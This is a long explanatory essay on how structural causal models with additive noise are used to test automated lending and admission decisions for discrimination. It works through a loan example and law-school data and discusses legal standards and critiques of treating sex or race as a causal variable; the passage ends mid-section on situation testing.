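# Structural causal models with additive noise in discrimination testing: what they assume and what fails when the assumptions are wrong

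## The question a discrimination audit asks, and the model used to answer it

Discrimination testing gathers evidence on whether a decision about a person, such as refusing a loan or a job, depended on a legally protected characteristic, such as sex or race. In the older, experimental methods, researchers send employers matched applications or send out actors with matching backstories. Over the past decade, computer scientists have added a method that uses a model instead of an experiment. The auditor writes down a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how the protected characteristic affected the rest of a person's record, and uses it to work out what the record would have been if that characteristic had been different. Most work of this kind makes three simplifying assumptions about the equations, and much of what the auditor can conclude depends on them.

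Take a woman who earns $80,000 a year and has $22,000 in her account. She applies for a loan at a bank whose software adds her salary to five times her balance and approves anyone whose total exceeds $225,000. Her total is $190,000, so the bank refuses her. She says: "I would have got the loan had I been a man." The bank answers that sex is not among the software's inputs. Both of them may be right. (The applicant is fictitious. The rule comes from a synthetic dataset in Alvarez and Ruggieri's *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025).)

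### Which man?

Nobody can observe both the decision a woman received and the decision she would have received as a man, so testing her claim of discrimination requires a stand-in. Lawyers call this stand-in the comparator, a real or hypothetical person of the other group with whom they compare the complainant (the person whose decision is under test). The EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, defines direct discrimination by how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that a complainant who can find no real comparator may therefore construct a hypothetical one.

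*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of comparator. One is the ceteris paribus ("all else equal") comparator, who differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute. Here he is a man with the same $80,000 and $22,000, and the bank refuses him too. An exact comparison of this kind can never show different treatment by this bank, whoever complains, because changing only an applicant's sex changes none of the software's inputs.

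In the best-known test of this kind, from the early 2000s, Bertrand and Mullainathan mailed employers pairs of fictitious CVs that matched except for the name, one common among black Americans and the other among white Americans. They counted callbacks and found evidence of discrimination. The design suits a decision-maker who might react to the name itself.

The other kind is the mutatis mutandis comparator ("with the necessary changes made"). The auditor changes the protected attribute and also whatever depends on it. If employers pay women less for being women, the applicant's male counterpart would have earned more than $80,000 and would probably have saved more as well. To get the loan, he needs a total more than $35,000 above hers, which would take just over $35,000 in extra salary, just over $7,000 in extra balance, or some mixture. The auditor uses the causal model to estimate whether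 her sex made that much difference. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a test of this kind, called counterfactual fairness.

The choice of comparator can decide a case. Álvarez and Ruggieri give the example of Clara, whose university considers only publications and refuses her tenure with 12 papers. It also refused Mike, who had 12, but gave tenure to Vincent, who had 18. With Mike as comparator, Clara's claim fails. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces mothers' output more than fathers'. If motherhood reduced hers by six papers, Vincent is the better match and the claim succeeds. The size of that reduction is a factual question, at least in principle, but modelling cannot settle whether the university should answer for it.

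The authors themselves have not quite made up their minds. In *Mutatis Mutandis* they decline to call either comparator the better one; in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* they call the adjusted comparison clearly preferable for anyone who regards sex or race as a social construct. (The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the whole exercise, on the ground that race is not a separable cause that one could switch while the person stays the same.)

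The two comparators are identical when the protected attribute has no effect on the rest of the applicant's record, and the choice between them matters more as that effect grows. Álvarez and Ruggieri ran both kinds of comparison on data from 21,790 law school applicants, with a simulated admission rule that used only grades and test scores. They compared each applicant's neighbourhood of 50 similar people with the comparator's, and flagged 61 non-white applicants under the ceteris paribus comparison and 337 under the mutatis mutandis one. For women, the counts were much closer, at 229 and 253. The difference was larger for non-white applicants because, in the fitted equations, being non-white lowered the admission test score by 4.64 points, while being female lowered it by 0.61.

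### Equations, arrows and interventions

To build the adjusted comparator an auditor has to say what depends on what. A structural causal model does this with one equation per variable:

W_j = f_j(parents of W_j, U_j)

W_j is a variable, such as salary. Its parents are the variables in the model that directly cause it, and f_j is the function that turns their values into a value for W_j. The noise term U_j covers everything outside the model that affects W_j. The word "noise" is misleading, because in the salary equation of a model this small, the term includes the applicant's schooling, negotiating talent, town and luck, which are most of what distinguishes her from other women. The auditor keeps it unchanged in the counterfactual, which makes the resulting man a version of her rather than an arbitrary man.

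The equals sign works in one direction only. If salary appears in the equation for balance, a pay rise changes the balance, but depositing a birthday cheque does not change the salary. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. In the loan case, where A is the protected attribute (A = 1 for women, A = 0 for men), arrows run from A to salary, from A to balance and from salary to balance. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than including it.

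An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Kusner and colleagues compare it to an outside agent forcing a value on the system, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. To apply the intervention do(A := 0), the auditor sets A to 0 and recomputes everything downstream. Salary changes because A is one of its parents, and balance changes because its parents include both A and salary. The mutatis mutandis comparator therefore requires only the intervention on A. For the ceteris paribus comparator, the auditor must also intervene on salary and balance to hold them at the complainant's actual values.

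We can use this notation to separate three things that people often confuse when they talk about "the effect of sex on lending". Ŷ denotes the bank's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval.

- How often do men get loans? This is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0), and the bank's files are enough to answer it.
- How often would applicants get loans if someone could set A to 0 for all of them? This is P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A := 0)), a prediction about acting on the world.
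- Would this woman, with her $80,000 and her $22,000, have got the loan had she been a man? This is P(Ŷ_{A←0} = 1 | A = 1, salary = 80,000, balance = 22,000), where the subscript marks the decision she would have received with A set to 0.

The first two questions generally have different answers. People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often, but giving people umbrellas does not make it rain. For sex, the two answers usually coincide within the model, because auditors draw no arrows into A and assume no hidden common causes, so a simple comparison of men with women gives the average effect. The complainant's question is different because it uses her actual record, which carries information about her particular noise terms. The same equations can therefore give different answers for two women with different records. No experiment can check the answer for her, because her outcome can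 be observed under only one sex. Two models can give the same predictions for every observation and every possible experiment but different answers about her, so her answer depends on the model's assumptions.

### The three assumptions

Alvarez and Ruggieri list three, all of them common in research on causal fairness.

Causal sufficiency means that the model has no hidden confounders (unmeasured common causes of two of its variables), so its noise terms are independent of one another. Unmeasured parental wealth violates this assumption if, for example, wealthy parents pay for the degree that raises their daughter's salary and also add money to her account.

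Acyclicity means that no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables. Savings and pay can violate this assumption, because someone with savings can turn down a bad job and wait for a better-paid one, which then adds to their savings.

Additive noise means that each variable equals a function of its causes plus its noise term:

W_j = f_j(parents of W_j) + U_j

A pay penalty that works as a percentage violates the additive-noise assumption. If women lose 15% of their pay, a woman who would otherwise earn $200,000 loses $30,000 and one who would otherwise earn $50,000 loses $7,500, so the effect of sex depends on the personal part of the salary and can't simply be added to it.

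Counterfactuals don't strictly require any of the three assumptions, as Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge, but the assumptions make the calculation easier. Additive noise is the clearest example, because it lets the auditor recover a person's noise term by subtracting the value of the function from the recorded value. Alvarez and Ruggieri single out causal sufficiency as "particularly deceitful", because a hidden confounder is difficult both to detect and to correct for.

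### What access to the software settles

An auditor of a human loan officer does not know how the applicant's sex affected her finances or how the officer makes decisions. The officer may be inconsistent or unaware of his own reasons, and the auditor cannot have the same woman apply to him repeatedly. Software removes the second uncertainty, because anyone with access to it can enter any record, real or invented, and get the decision the bank would have made. In the loan case, the rule is even written down. Once the auditor has a male counterpart's salary and balance, she can calculate the decision he would receive, so the only uncertainty is how A affects those two figures.

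Some auditors do only the part of the audit that needs no causal model. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) resets each candidate's protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the privileged group, holds "merit" features such as education fixed, and scores the candidate again. This takes two queries per decision. On a standard census dataset, reviewing the 5% of decisions this method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed candidates, against 6% for a review guided by group membership. "Harmed" here means that the reset itself turns a rejection into an acceptance, so the 55% measures how well the method ranks decisions for review, not how much discrimination it misses. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap in selection rates between the groups but did not bring it within the legal threshold, because the merit features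 still correlated with the protected ones. If a bank uses only salary and balance, this correlation accounts for the whole gap.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate how an innocent-looking input can disadvantage a racial group. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and that members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge members of that race, even if it never records race.

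An auditor who wants to include this route has to model it, and cannot look up the right model. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the equations as a view that experts and interested parties have agreed on, not necessarily the only or the correct one.

### What the finding is worth in law

If the audit concludes that the applicant's male counterpart would have got the loan, she has at most prima facie evidence, which is enough for a judge to presume discrimination unless the bank rebuts it. Under Article 9 of the EU directive on goods and services, once she establishes facts that support this presumption, the bank must prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. Access to the software also matters because, according to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a defendant's refusal to hand over relevant information can itself be grounds for a prima facie case.

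The case would mainly be one of indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The complainant need not show that the bank intended harm. Weerts and colleagues give a similar example, in which an employer who sets new recruits' pay by their past salaries may be discriminating indirectly because the practice perpetuates the gender pay gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that indirect discrimination can stay hidden, which makes it difficult to show without some tool.

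The bank may still win, because the law permits an indirectly discriminatory practice if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, whereas direct discrimination has only a few narrow exceptions. The bank will argue that salary and balance predict repayment. Courts assess that argument case by case, and a model of how sex affects salary is irrelevant to their assessment.

The legal definition also concerns a disadvantage to persons of one sex, while the counterfactual finding concerns only one woman. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that a model can harm a group without harming every member. Likewise, one woman's reversed decision does not establish a pattern, so she would want evidence about other women too. How a judge would treat any of this is largely guesswork because, according to Alvarez and Ruggieri, causal fairness methods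 are not yet used outside academia.

In the United States, the finding in the loan case now has a weaker legal basis. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the "effects test", the nearest American equivalent of indirect discrimination, from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau reasoned that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never permitted such tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

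## Writing down the variables, arrows and equations

An auditor starts with the decision and works backwards. The bank's software uses only salary and balance, so the auditor has to model those two figures. The third variable is A, the applicant's sex. The auditor can leave out anything that directly affects only one of the two figures. For example, occupation can be left out if women tend to work in lower-paid occupations and occupation affects the balance only through pay. In a linear model with additive noise, the coefficient on A then includes the part of the pay gap that arises through occupation, and the noise term includes all other differences between occupations.

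Suppose, though, that some occupations also pay irregularly, so people in them keep more cash in the bank. Occupation then directly affects both figures and becomes a hidden confounder if the auditor leaves it out. She should include it if she has the data.

### Placing the protected attribute

Auditors almost always draw A with no arrows into it. For sex this is easy to defend, since a person's salary or bank balance doesn't determine their sex. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) say in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that the assumption often holds in real data. It is less safe for other attributes. A person's religion depends partly on where she comes from, and her race depends on her mother's race. Kusner and colleagues would count such causes as protected attributes too, so if A includes race, it should also include mother's race.

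Even for sex, which nothing in the model causes, the bank's files may not be a fair sample, because they contain only people who applied. If badly paid women apply less often than badly paid men, the files understate the pay gap.

When a complainant alleges discrimination by both race and sex, the auditor can model two attributes or a single combined one. Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both on the law school data, again with neighbourhoods of 50 people. They flagged 20 non-white women when they tested race and sex separately and required both tests to be positive, and 148 when they treated "non-white woman" as one attribute. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since two positive results are harder to get than one. But most of the additional women had a negative result on the separate test for sex, where the effect was small.

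### Choosing the arrows, functions and noise

In the loan case, the auditor draws the last arrow from salary to balance because people earn money before they save it. If she is unsure whether an arrow is needed, she should draw it unless it would create a loop. Leaving it out fixes its coefficient at zero whatever the data, while including an unnecessary arrow does little harm because the regression will give it a coefficient near zero.

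Some people will want to leave out an arrow for moral reasons. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes a strict meritocrat who accepts that race may affect how many hours a student studies, but thinks a fairness test should not adjust those hours. The bank could likewise argue that a woman is responsible for how much she saves out of a given salary. The auditor should keep this moral argument separate from the factual question of whether sex affects saving. She can draw the arrow, estimate it, and report the result with and without that path.

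Next the auditor chooses a function for each variable. Salary's only parent is A, which takes two values, so any function of it amounts to two numbers and there is almost nothing to choose. Balance depends on both A and salary, and using a straight line for salary means assuming that people keep the same share of each extra dollar whether they earn $30,000 or $300,000, and that this share is the same for men and women. She can plot the data and add a curve or an interaction if the line fits badly.

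With additive noise and a complete record, the analyst can find each person's noise term by subtracting the equation's prediction from the observed value, so she doesn't need to know how the noise is distributed. She would need the distribution to simulate new applicants, or if part of the model were unobserved. She does have to assume that the noise is independent of the variables on the right-hand side of the equation. Fitting the model cannot guarantee this, because least-squares regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with those variables even when the true noise is correlated with them.

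To fit the equations, she first regresses salary on A, which gives the difference between women's and men's average pay. She then regresses balance on A and salary. The residuals are her estimates of the noise terms. Regression software also returns coefficients when the graph is wrong, and the output doesn't show that they are meaningless.

### The two models in full

The loan model, with A = 1 for women, is:

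X1 = −15,000·A + U1

X2 = −1,200·A + 0.3·X1 + U2

Approve if X1 + 5·X2 > 225,000

X1 is salary and X2 is account balance. U1 averages 100,000 because it includes the intercept, and U2 averages zero. A woman earns $15,000 less than she would have earned as a man, and has $1,200 less in her account than a man with the same salary and U2. The model adapts Alvarez and Ruggieri's published example by replacing its random penalties for women with their averages. These numbers were not estimated from real applicants.

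The law school model uses real data. R = 1 for non-white applicants and S = 1 for women:

GPA = b_G + r_G·R + s_G·S + U_G

LSAT = b_L + r_L·R + s_L·S + U_L

Admit if 0.6·GPA + 0.4·LSAT > 20.8

GPA is the undergraduate grade average and LSAT is the admission test score. The b terms are intercepts, and the r and s terms are the effects of race and sex. The effects on the test score given earlier are r_L = −4.64 and s_L = −0.61. Grades run only to 4 and test scores to 48, so grades can add at most 2.4 points to an applicant's total and the test at most 19.2. An error in r_L therefore matters far more than an error in r_G.

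There is no arrow between grades and test scores, although a capable student will tend to do well in both. Kusner and colleagues deal with this in two ways. In the additive version they let the two noise terms correlate with each other, as long as both are independent of race and sex. In the other version they add an unobserved variable K, the student's knowledge, which affects both results:

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + k_G·K + r_G·R + s_G·S, σ_G)

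LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + k_L·K + r_L·R + s_L·S))

K follows a standard normal distribution. Because of the exponential, race multiplies the expected test score instead of adding a fixed number of points, so its effect in points is larger for a student who knows more. A student's record also no longer determines her unobserved part exactly, so the auditor gets a range of plausible values for K. The two versions can therefore give the same student different counterfactual scores, even though the arrows from race and sex are the same in both.

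### Where the graph comes from

Alvarez and Ruggieri rely on the parties and experts agreeing on the graph. This suits a legal dispute, where a finding is of little use if the other side rejects its premises. But it also lets either side block the test by refusing to agree, and a bank that expects to lose has a strong reason to dispute the arrow from sex to salary. If the parties agree on a wrong graph, they will compare the complainant with a man who is not a suitable comparator.

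Experts can estimate the sizes of effects as well as help decide which arrows to draw. A labour economist could say roughly how large the pay penalty is in the applicant's line of work, which the bank's files alone might not show. But Russell and colleagues point out that experts may disagree about whether an effect exists, which way it runs, how large it is and what form it takes, and that the data may not settle the disagreement without untestable assumptions. Kusner and colleagues advise treating whatever cannot be tested as conjecture, open to revision when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

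Causal discovery algorithms look for graphs that fit the pattern of dependence and independence in the data. They are attractive when there are many variables, since ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 acyclic graphs. Most of these algorithms return an equivalence class, which is a set of graphs that imply the same independences. Choosing among those graphs from the data requires stronger assumptions. Many of the algorithms also assume there are no hidden confounders, which is one of the things an auditor would most like to check.

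In the loan case, there are 12 possible graphs with no arrows into A. An auditor with a few thousand records generated by the loan model could reject ten of them, because each of the ten implies an independence that is absent from the data. The remaining two both have arrows from A to salary and from A to balance, and differ only in whether salary affects balance or balance affects salary. The auditor cannot tell these two apart by testing for independence.

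The complainant does not need to know which way that last arrow points, because in a linear model with additive noise, changing A changes each of her figures by the average difference between men and women in either case.

### When several graphs remain

The auditor can run the audit under each graph and see whether the verdict changes. The complainant's male counterpart gets the loan only if his total is more than $35,000 above hers. Under the full graph it is $43,500 above, so he gets the loan. Removing the arrow from A to balance reduces the difference to just under $38,000, since a man's higher salary still raises his balance, and he still gets the loan. Removing the arrow from A to salary instead reduces the difference to $6,000, and the bank refuses him. Most of the argument between the parties should therefore be about the arrow from A to salary.

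Russell and colleagues studied how to train a decision rule that is fair under several causal models at once. Each model can imply a different counterfactual for the same person, so each adds constraints, and in the limit of adding models, only a rule that gives everyone the same answer satisfies them all. They therefore let a person's actual and counterfactual predictions differ by up to a chosen tolerance under each model, and penalised larger differences during training. They tested this on the two law school models and on two models of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Tightening the tolerance made the predictions less accurate, but on the COMPAS data they remained more accurate than a constant prediction.

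They also reject averaging over the models, because an average prediction can be unfair to a person under every model, and because a regulator may want to limit the worst case. The same objections arguably apply to averaging verdicts.

An auditor who reports a 50% chance of discrimination because two graphs disagree hides the arrow they disagree about, which is what the parties should be debating. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised the more basic difficulty that somebody has to supply the finite list of candidate models the method needs.

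A partly known graph is sometimes enough. Zuo and colleagues sort the other variables into definite descendants of A (those it affects in every graph still possible), definite non-descendants and possible descendants. They prove that if A has no causes, the third group is empty. In data on 395 school students, they found that sex affected only study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking. An auditor can leave every non-descendant unchanged in the counterfactual record, and changing A cannot change a decision that uses only non-descendants. She still needs equations for the descendants, because the method does not give effect sizes. The proof assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

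Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, generate the list of graphs automatically. The auditor supplies restrictions, such as "sex comes before everything else", instead of a complete graph. The method then draws bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from the data, runs a discovery algorithm on each, and lists every graph in each resulting equivalence class. For each graph, it fits linear equations and computes everyone's counterfactual. The output is the average share of decisions that switch, with a 95% interval across the graphs.

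They first tried it on 1,000 synthetic records with a protected attribute A and two features, using 100 bootstrap samples. For a logistic regression classifier, these were the shares of negative decisions that became positive when A changed from 0 to 1:

| Restriction on the graphs | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0–60.0% |
| A comes before X1 and X2 | 57.9% | 50.0–66.7% |
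| Full ordering of the variables | 57.6% | 50.0–62.6% |
| No arrow from A to X1 | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| No arrow from A to X2 | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

Putting A first accounted for nearly all of the difference, and ordering the other two variables added almost nothing, as in the loan case. The figure without restrictions is probably low because a chain from A to X1 to X2 implies the same independences as two other graphs. In both of those, A is an effect of X1, so changing A affects neither X1 nor X2, and including all three graphs lowers the average to about a third. Much of the uncertainty in the first row is therefore about whether something like salary could cause something like sex, a possibility auditors can ignore.

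The fourth row is more worrying because forbidding the true arrow produced a narrow interval around the wrong answer. The interval measures only how much the answer varies across the permitted graphs, so an error they all share does not widen it.

On the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. With race, age and sex placed first, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have had the opposite prediction had they been black. Between 28% and 39% of the black defendants predicted to reoffend would have had the opposite prediction had they been white. The intervals around these estimates were at most five percentage points wide, and two had zero width, but the method assumes there are no hidden confounders, so the intervals don't include any error from them.

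The ordering of variables also mattered in the Adult data, which contain 48,842 census records. Without restrictions, the audit of classifiers predicting high income suggested no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. With sex, age, race and native country placed first, it found discrimination against women with high confidence, even though the graphs differed more in their individual arrows. This result needs checking because the study reports 29 different equivalence classes under the restrictions but used only ten bootstrap samples, each of which can produce only one class.

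### Whether sex can be a separate variable

All these graphs have a node for sex with arrows leading out of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the node itself. A cause and its effect are separate things, like a thrown rock and a broken window. In a constitutive relation, the parts make up the whole rather than cause it, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. Their main example is religion. It would be odd to say that being Catholic causes a person to believe in the resurrection and attend Mass, because Catholicism does not exist apart from such beliefs and practices. They argue that sex, as a social status, likewise consists partly of the things that causal models list as its effects, such as the careers people consider suitable for women.

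If that is right, the model violates modularity, the assumption that one can change one mechanism and leave the others as they were. In the 1970s, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Women applied more often to the competitive departments, and within departments the gap disappeared. A causal analyst separates the direct effect of sex from its effect through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. In their view, sex would mean something different in a world where women applied to mathematics as often as men, and they doubt that admission figures from that world could be used to judge whether Berkeley discriminated in ours.

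They also argue that sex discrimination is a distinctive moral wrong because sex has social consequences. Rejecting people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the same way, because nothing else in social life depends on earlobes. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, concludes that a causal effect alone cannot establish discrimination, since calling an action discrimination both describes and condemns it.

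Alvarez and Ruggieri answer that the critics overlook the structural model's equations, which change salary and balance when the auditor changes A. She therefore does not assume that a woman could become a man with everything else unchanged. Kusner and colleagues add that an intervention on sex is shorthand for many smaller interventions, which may each be possible alone but are impossible together. For the loan applicant, these might include a different name on her CV, different advice at school and a different first pay offer.

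This reply fully answers the objection to the ceteris paribus comparison. It also partly answers the argument from modularity, because the total counterfactual changes only A, for one person, and leaves the rest of society as it was. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can stop attending Mass without changing what Catholicism is. The modularity argument is much harder to answer when an auditor counts only some of the paths from A, because she must then change the person's sex in the model while holding fixed some features that may be part of sex.

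The reply does not address the noise term. The loan model divides the applicant's $80,000 salary into a $15,000 penalty for being a woman and a remainder that would stay the same if she were a man. That remainder includes how she negotiates and which jobs she thought of applying for. If being a woman partly consists of such things, there may be no fact about where to divide the salary, even in a model that lets salary change with A.

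Two ways around the problem help only a little. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. Defining the effect of sex as the effect of perceived sex could cover the employers who set the applicant's pay, but not the bank's software, which has no information about her sex. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which the auditor leaves every equation intact and works out what background conditions would have had to differ. This avoids assuming modularity, but the auditor still has to decide which of those conditions stay the same.

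An auditor can also use the same calculation to make a weaker claim. The man in the loan model differs from the average man by as much as the applicant differs from the average woman, so the auditor can present him as a matched comparator without asserting that sex caused the difference between him and the applicant. The auditor then has to argue that he is the right man to compare with the applicant, which depends on what the bank owes its applicants.

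## Computing the counterfactual and comparing decisions

Once the equations are specified, the auditor can work out the record the applicant would have had as a man. The standard method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. In abduction, the auditor uses the applicant's actual record to find her noise terms. In action, the auditor changes A. In prediction, the auditor reruns the equations with the new value of A and the same noise terms.

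### The loan applicant as a man

The applicant has A = 1, a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $22,000. For abduction, the auditor rearranges each equation so that the noise term stands alone:

U1 = X1 + 15,000·A = 80,000 + 15,000 = 95,000

U2 = X2 + 1,200·A − 0.3·X1 = 22,000 + 1,200 − 24,000 = −800

U1 averages 100,000, so the applicant earns $5,000 less than the average woman, for reasons the model treats as unrelated to her sex. U2 averages zero, so she has $800 less in her account than the average woman with the same salary.

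Action sets A to 0, and the two penalties disappear. Prediction then gives the counterfactual record, which is the set of features she would have had as a man:

X1 = 95,000

X2 = 0.3 × 95,000 − 800 = 27,700

X1 + 5·X2 = 95,000 + 138,500 = 233,500

The cutoff is $225,000, so the bank would have approved him. If the model is right, so is her claim.

The total rises by $43,500. The extra salary accounts for $15,000 of this, and the $1,200 balance penalty, which the bank counts five times, accounts for $6,000. The remaining $22,500 comes from money he would have saved out of the higher salary. More than half of the difference therefore depends on the coefficient of 0.3, which is not directly related to sex.

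Every woman's total rises by the same $43,500, because the equations are linear and the noise is additive. The auditor can therefore skip the three steps for everyone else and look for refused women whose totals are above $181,500. The equal increase also means that each woman keeps the position among men that she had among women, which is called rank preservation.

Sign errors are easy to make in abduction because the auditor has to subtract every causal term from the recorded value, and subtracting a negative term means adding its absolute value. In a worked example with the equation X3 = β1·X1 + β2·X2 + U3, Alvarez and Ruggieri give the noise term as X3 − β1·X1 + β2·X2, where the last sign should be a minus. The error appears in the appendix of the 2023 version of their paper and again in the 2025 version. It is probably a misprint, since their general formula is correct and the counterfactual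 balance they report for one applicant is about what the correct sign gives.

Copying the misprint into the loan case would give the applicant's male counterpart a balance of $75,700, which anyone would notice. A smaller slip is more dangerous. If the auditor subtracts the $1,200 instead of adding it, U2 becomes −3,200, the counterpart's total falls to $221,500 and the bank refuses him. The auditor can catch this by putting the noise terms back into the equations with A still at 1. The results should be exactly $80,000 and $22,000, but with this slip the balance is $19,600.

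### What each assumption makes easier

Because the noise is additive, only one value of U1 is compatible with her salary, so the auditor gets a single male counterfactual for her rather than a range of them.

Because the model is acyclic, the auditor can solve each equation once, in causal order, without revising earlier figures. If savings also affected pay, the new balance would change the $95,000 salary, and she would have to solve for salary and balance together.

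Causal sufficiency makes the noise terms independent, so the auditor can fit each equation separately and read the 0.3 in the balance equation as the effect of salary. If parental wealth raised both salary and balance, the regression would attribute part of that wealth's effect on balance to salary. The coefficient would then be wrong, though the verdict might still be right. Calculating the noise terms by subtraction doesn't require them to be independent. Kusner and colleagues calculate residuals the same way for law students, even though the two noise terms in that model may be correlated.

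### When the noise has to be simulated

A record often doesn't determine the noise. Suppose the bank also recorded whether applicants own a home. If the applicant doesn't own one, the auditor learns only that the noise term in the home-ownership equation is below the level at which she would have bought. Abduction then means using Bayes' theorem to find the distribution of the noise terms given the record, and with several continuous variables that distribution usually has no formula.

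*Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) gives an algorithm for this general case, including models with hidden confounders. In the loan case, suppose the auditor adds parental wealth as an unobserved cause of both salary and balance. The program draws, say, 1,000 values of wealth from an assumed distribution. For each one, it solves for the U1 that makes the salary exactly $80,000, and gives the draw a low weight if that U1 is very unusual. It then resamples the 1,000 draws in proportion to their weights, and repeats the solving, weighting and resampling for the balance. The result is a sample of backgrounds that could plausibly have produced this applicant. The auditor then sets A to 0, runs the equations forward to get 1,000 simulated men, and reports the share who get the loan.

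In the current loan model, all 1,000 men would have the same salary and balance, because the penalties don't depend on wealth. Their salaries and balances would differ if, for example, women from rich families lost less pay.

With additive noise, the program can solve for the noise by subtraction. The solving step also works whenever more noise always means a higher value, because then at most one noise value fits, and the program can find it by repeatedly halving the range.

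The simulation requires the auditor to know the whole model, including the distribution of a variable nobody has measured. It can also look more precise than it is. Karvanen and colleagues tested it on random linear models with normally distributed noise, where they could calculate the right answer exactly. With ten variables, nine of them known, 1,000 draws gave nearly the correct spread. With fifty variables, nine of them known, the spread from 1,000 draws averaged only 38% of the correct value, because resampling kept copying the same few draws. A million draws brought it to 95%, at about two minutes a run. An auditor who used too few draws would report a narrower range of counterfactual men than the model supports.

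For simple models, the choice between simulation and plain residuals may hardly matter. Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both in their law school audit, where race and sex affect only two scores. They found no difference in the results and kept the residuals because that method takes less computing.

### Counterfactual fairness

Once the auditor has the counterfactual record, the simplest test is to compare the two decisions. Kusner and colleagues call a rule counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every actual value a of the protected attribute, every alternative a′ and every decision y,

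P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the definition describe the same person, with record x and actual protected attribute a. On the left A keeps its value, and on the right the auditor changes it. The definition uses probabilities because the noise may be uncertain, but with additive noise and a fixed rule like the bank's, each probability is 0 or 1. For the loan applicant, the probability of approval is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the bank's rule does not satisfy the definition.

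Matching the two sides on average would not be enough. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect of A would still be zero.

A bank could pass the test by scoring applicants on their noise terms, which A does not affect. Kusner and colleagues did this for law students, predicting first-year grades from the parts of each student's earlier grades and test score that race and sex did not explain. Their predictions were only slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that used the raw grades and test scores and 0.873 for one that also used race and sex.

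In the loan case, scoring on noise terms amounts to adding $43,500 to every woman's total. The applicant would get her loan, and a man with the same $80,000 and $22,000 would not. He could reasonably ask why, and Kusner and colleagues would answer that the two are not alike, because his U1 is 80,000 and hers is 95,000. An auditor who matches a man and a woman on salary is comparing people with different noise terms rather than asking what one person would have earned as the other sex. A bank that followed this reasoning would have to use sex as an input, and the man would then have a complaint of direct discrimination.

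Some papers use the same name for a weaker test. Karvanen and colleagues hold fixed every non-sensitive variable that directly affects the outcome, such as income and savings in the case of default, and change only the rest. They tested three models of default risk on 1,000 simulated applicants. For each applicant, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest predicted risk across all combinations of gender and ethnicity. The model that used every variable had gaps of up to 57 percentage points. The second model, which left out gender and ethnicity, had gaps of up to 25 points. The third, which used only the non-sensitive direct causes of default, had no gaps.

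The third result follows from the definition. If the test holds those variables fixed and the model uses no others, the model's prediction cannot change. The bank in the loan case would also pass if salary and balance directly affect repayment. An auditor who reports that a rule is "counterfactually fair" therefore needs to say which variables she allowed to change.

### Comparing neighbours

Counterfactual fairness compares the applicant with one imaginary man. The bank could answer that the two decisions differ only because the pair happened to fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Situation testing meets this objection by comparing groups of real applicants. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) labels a person as discriminated against if decisions on similar people inside the protected group differ significantly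 from decisions on similar people outside it.

For the loan applicant, the auditor finds the k women in the bank's files whose records are most like hers and the k men whose records are most like hers. She then calculates the difference in refusal rates:

Δp = p_c − p_t

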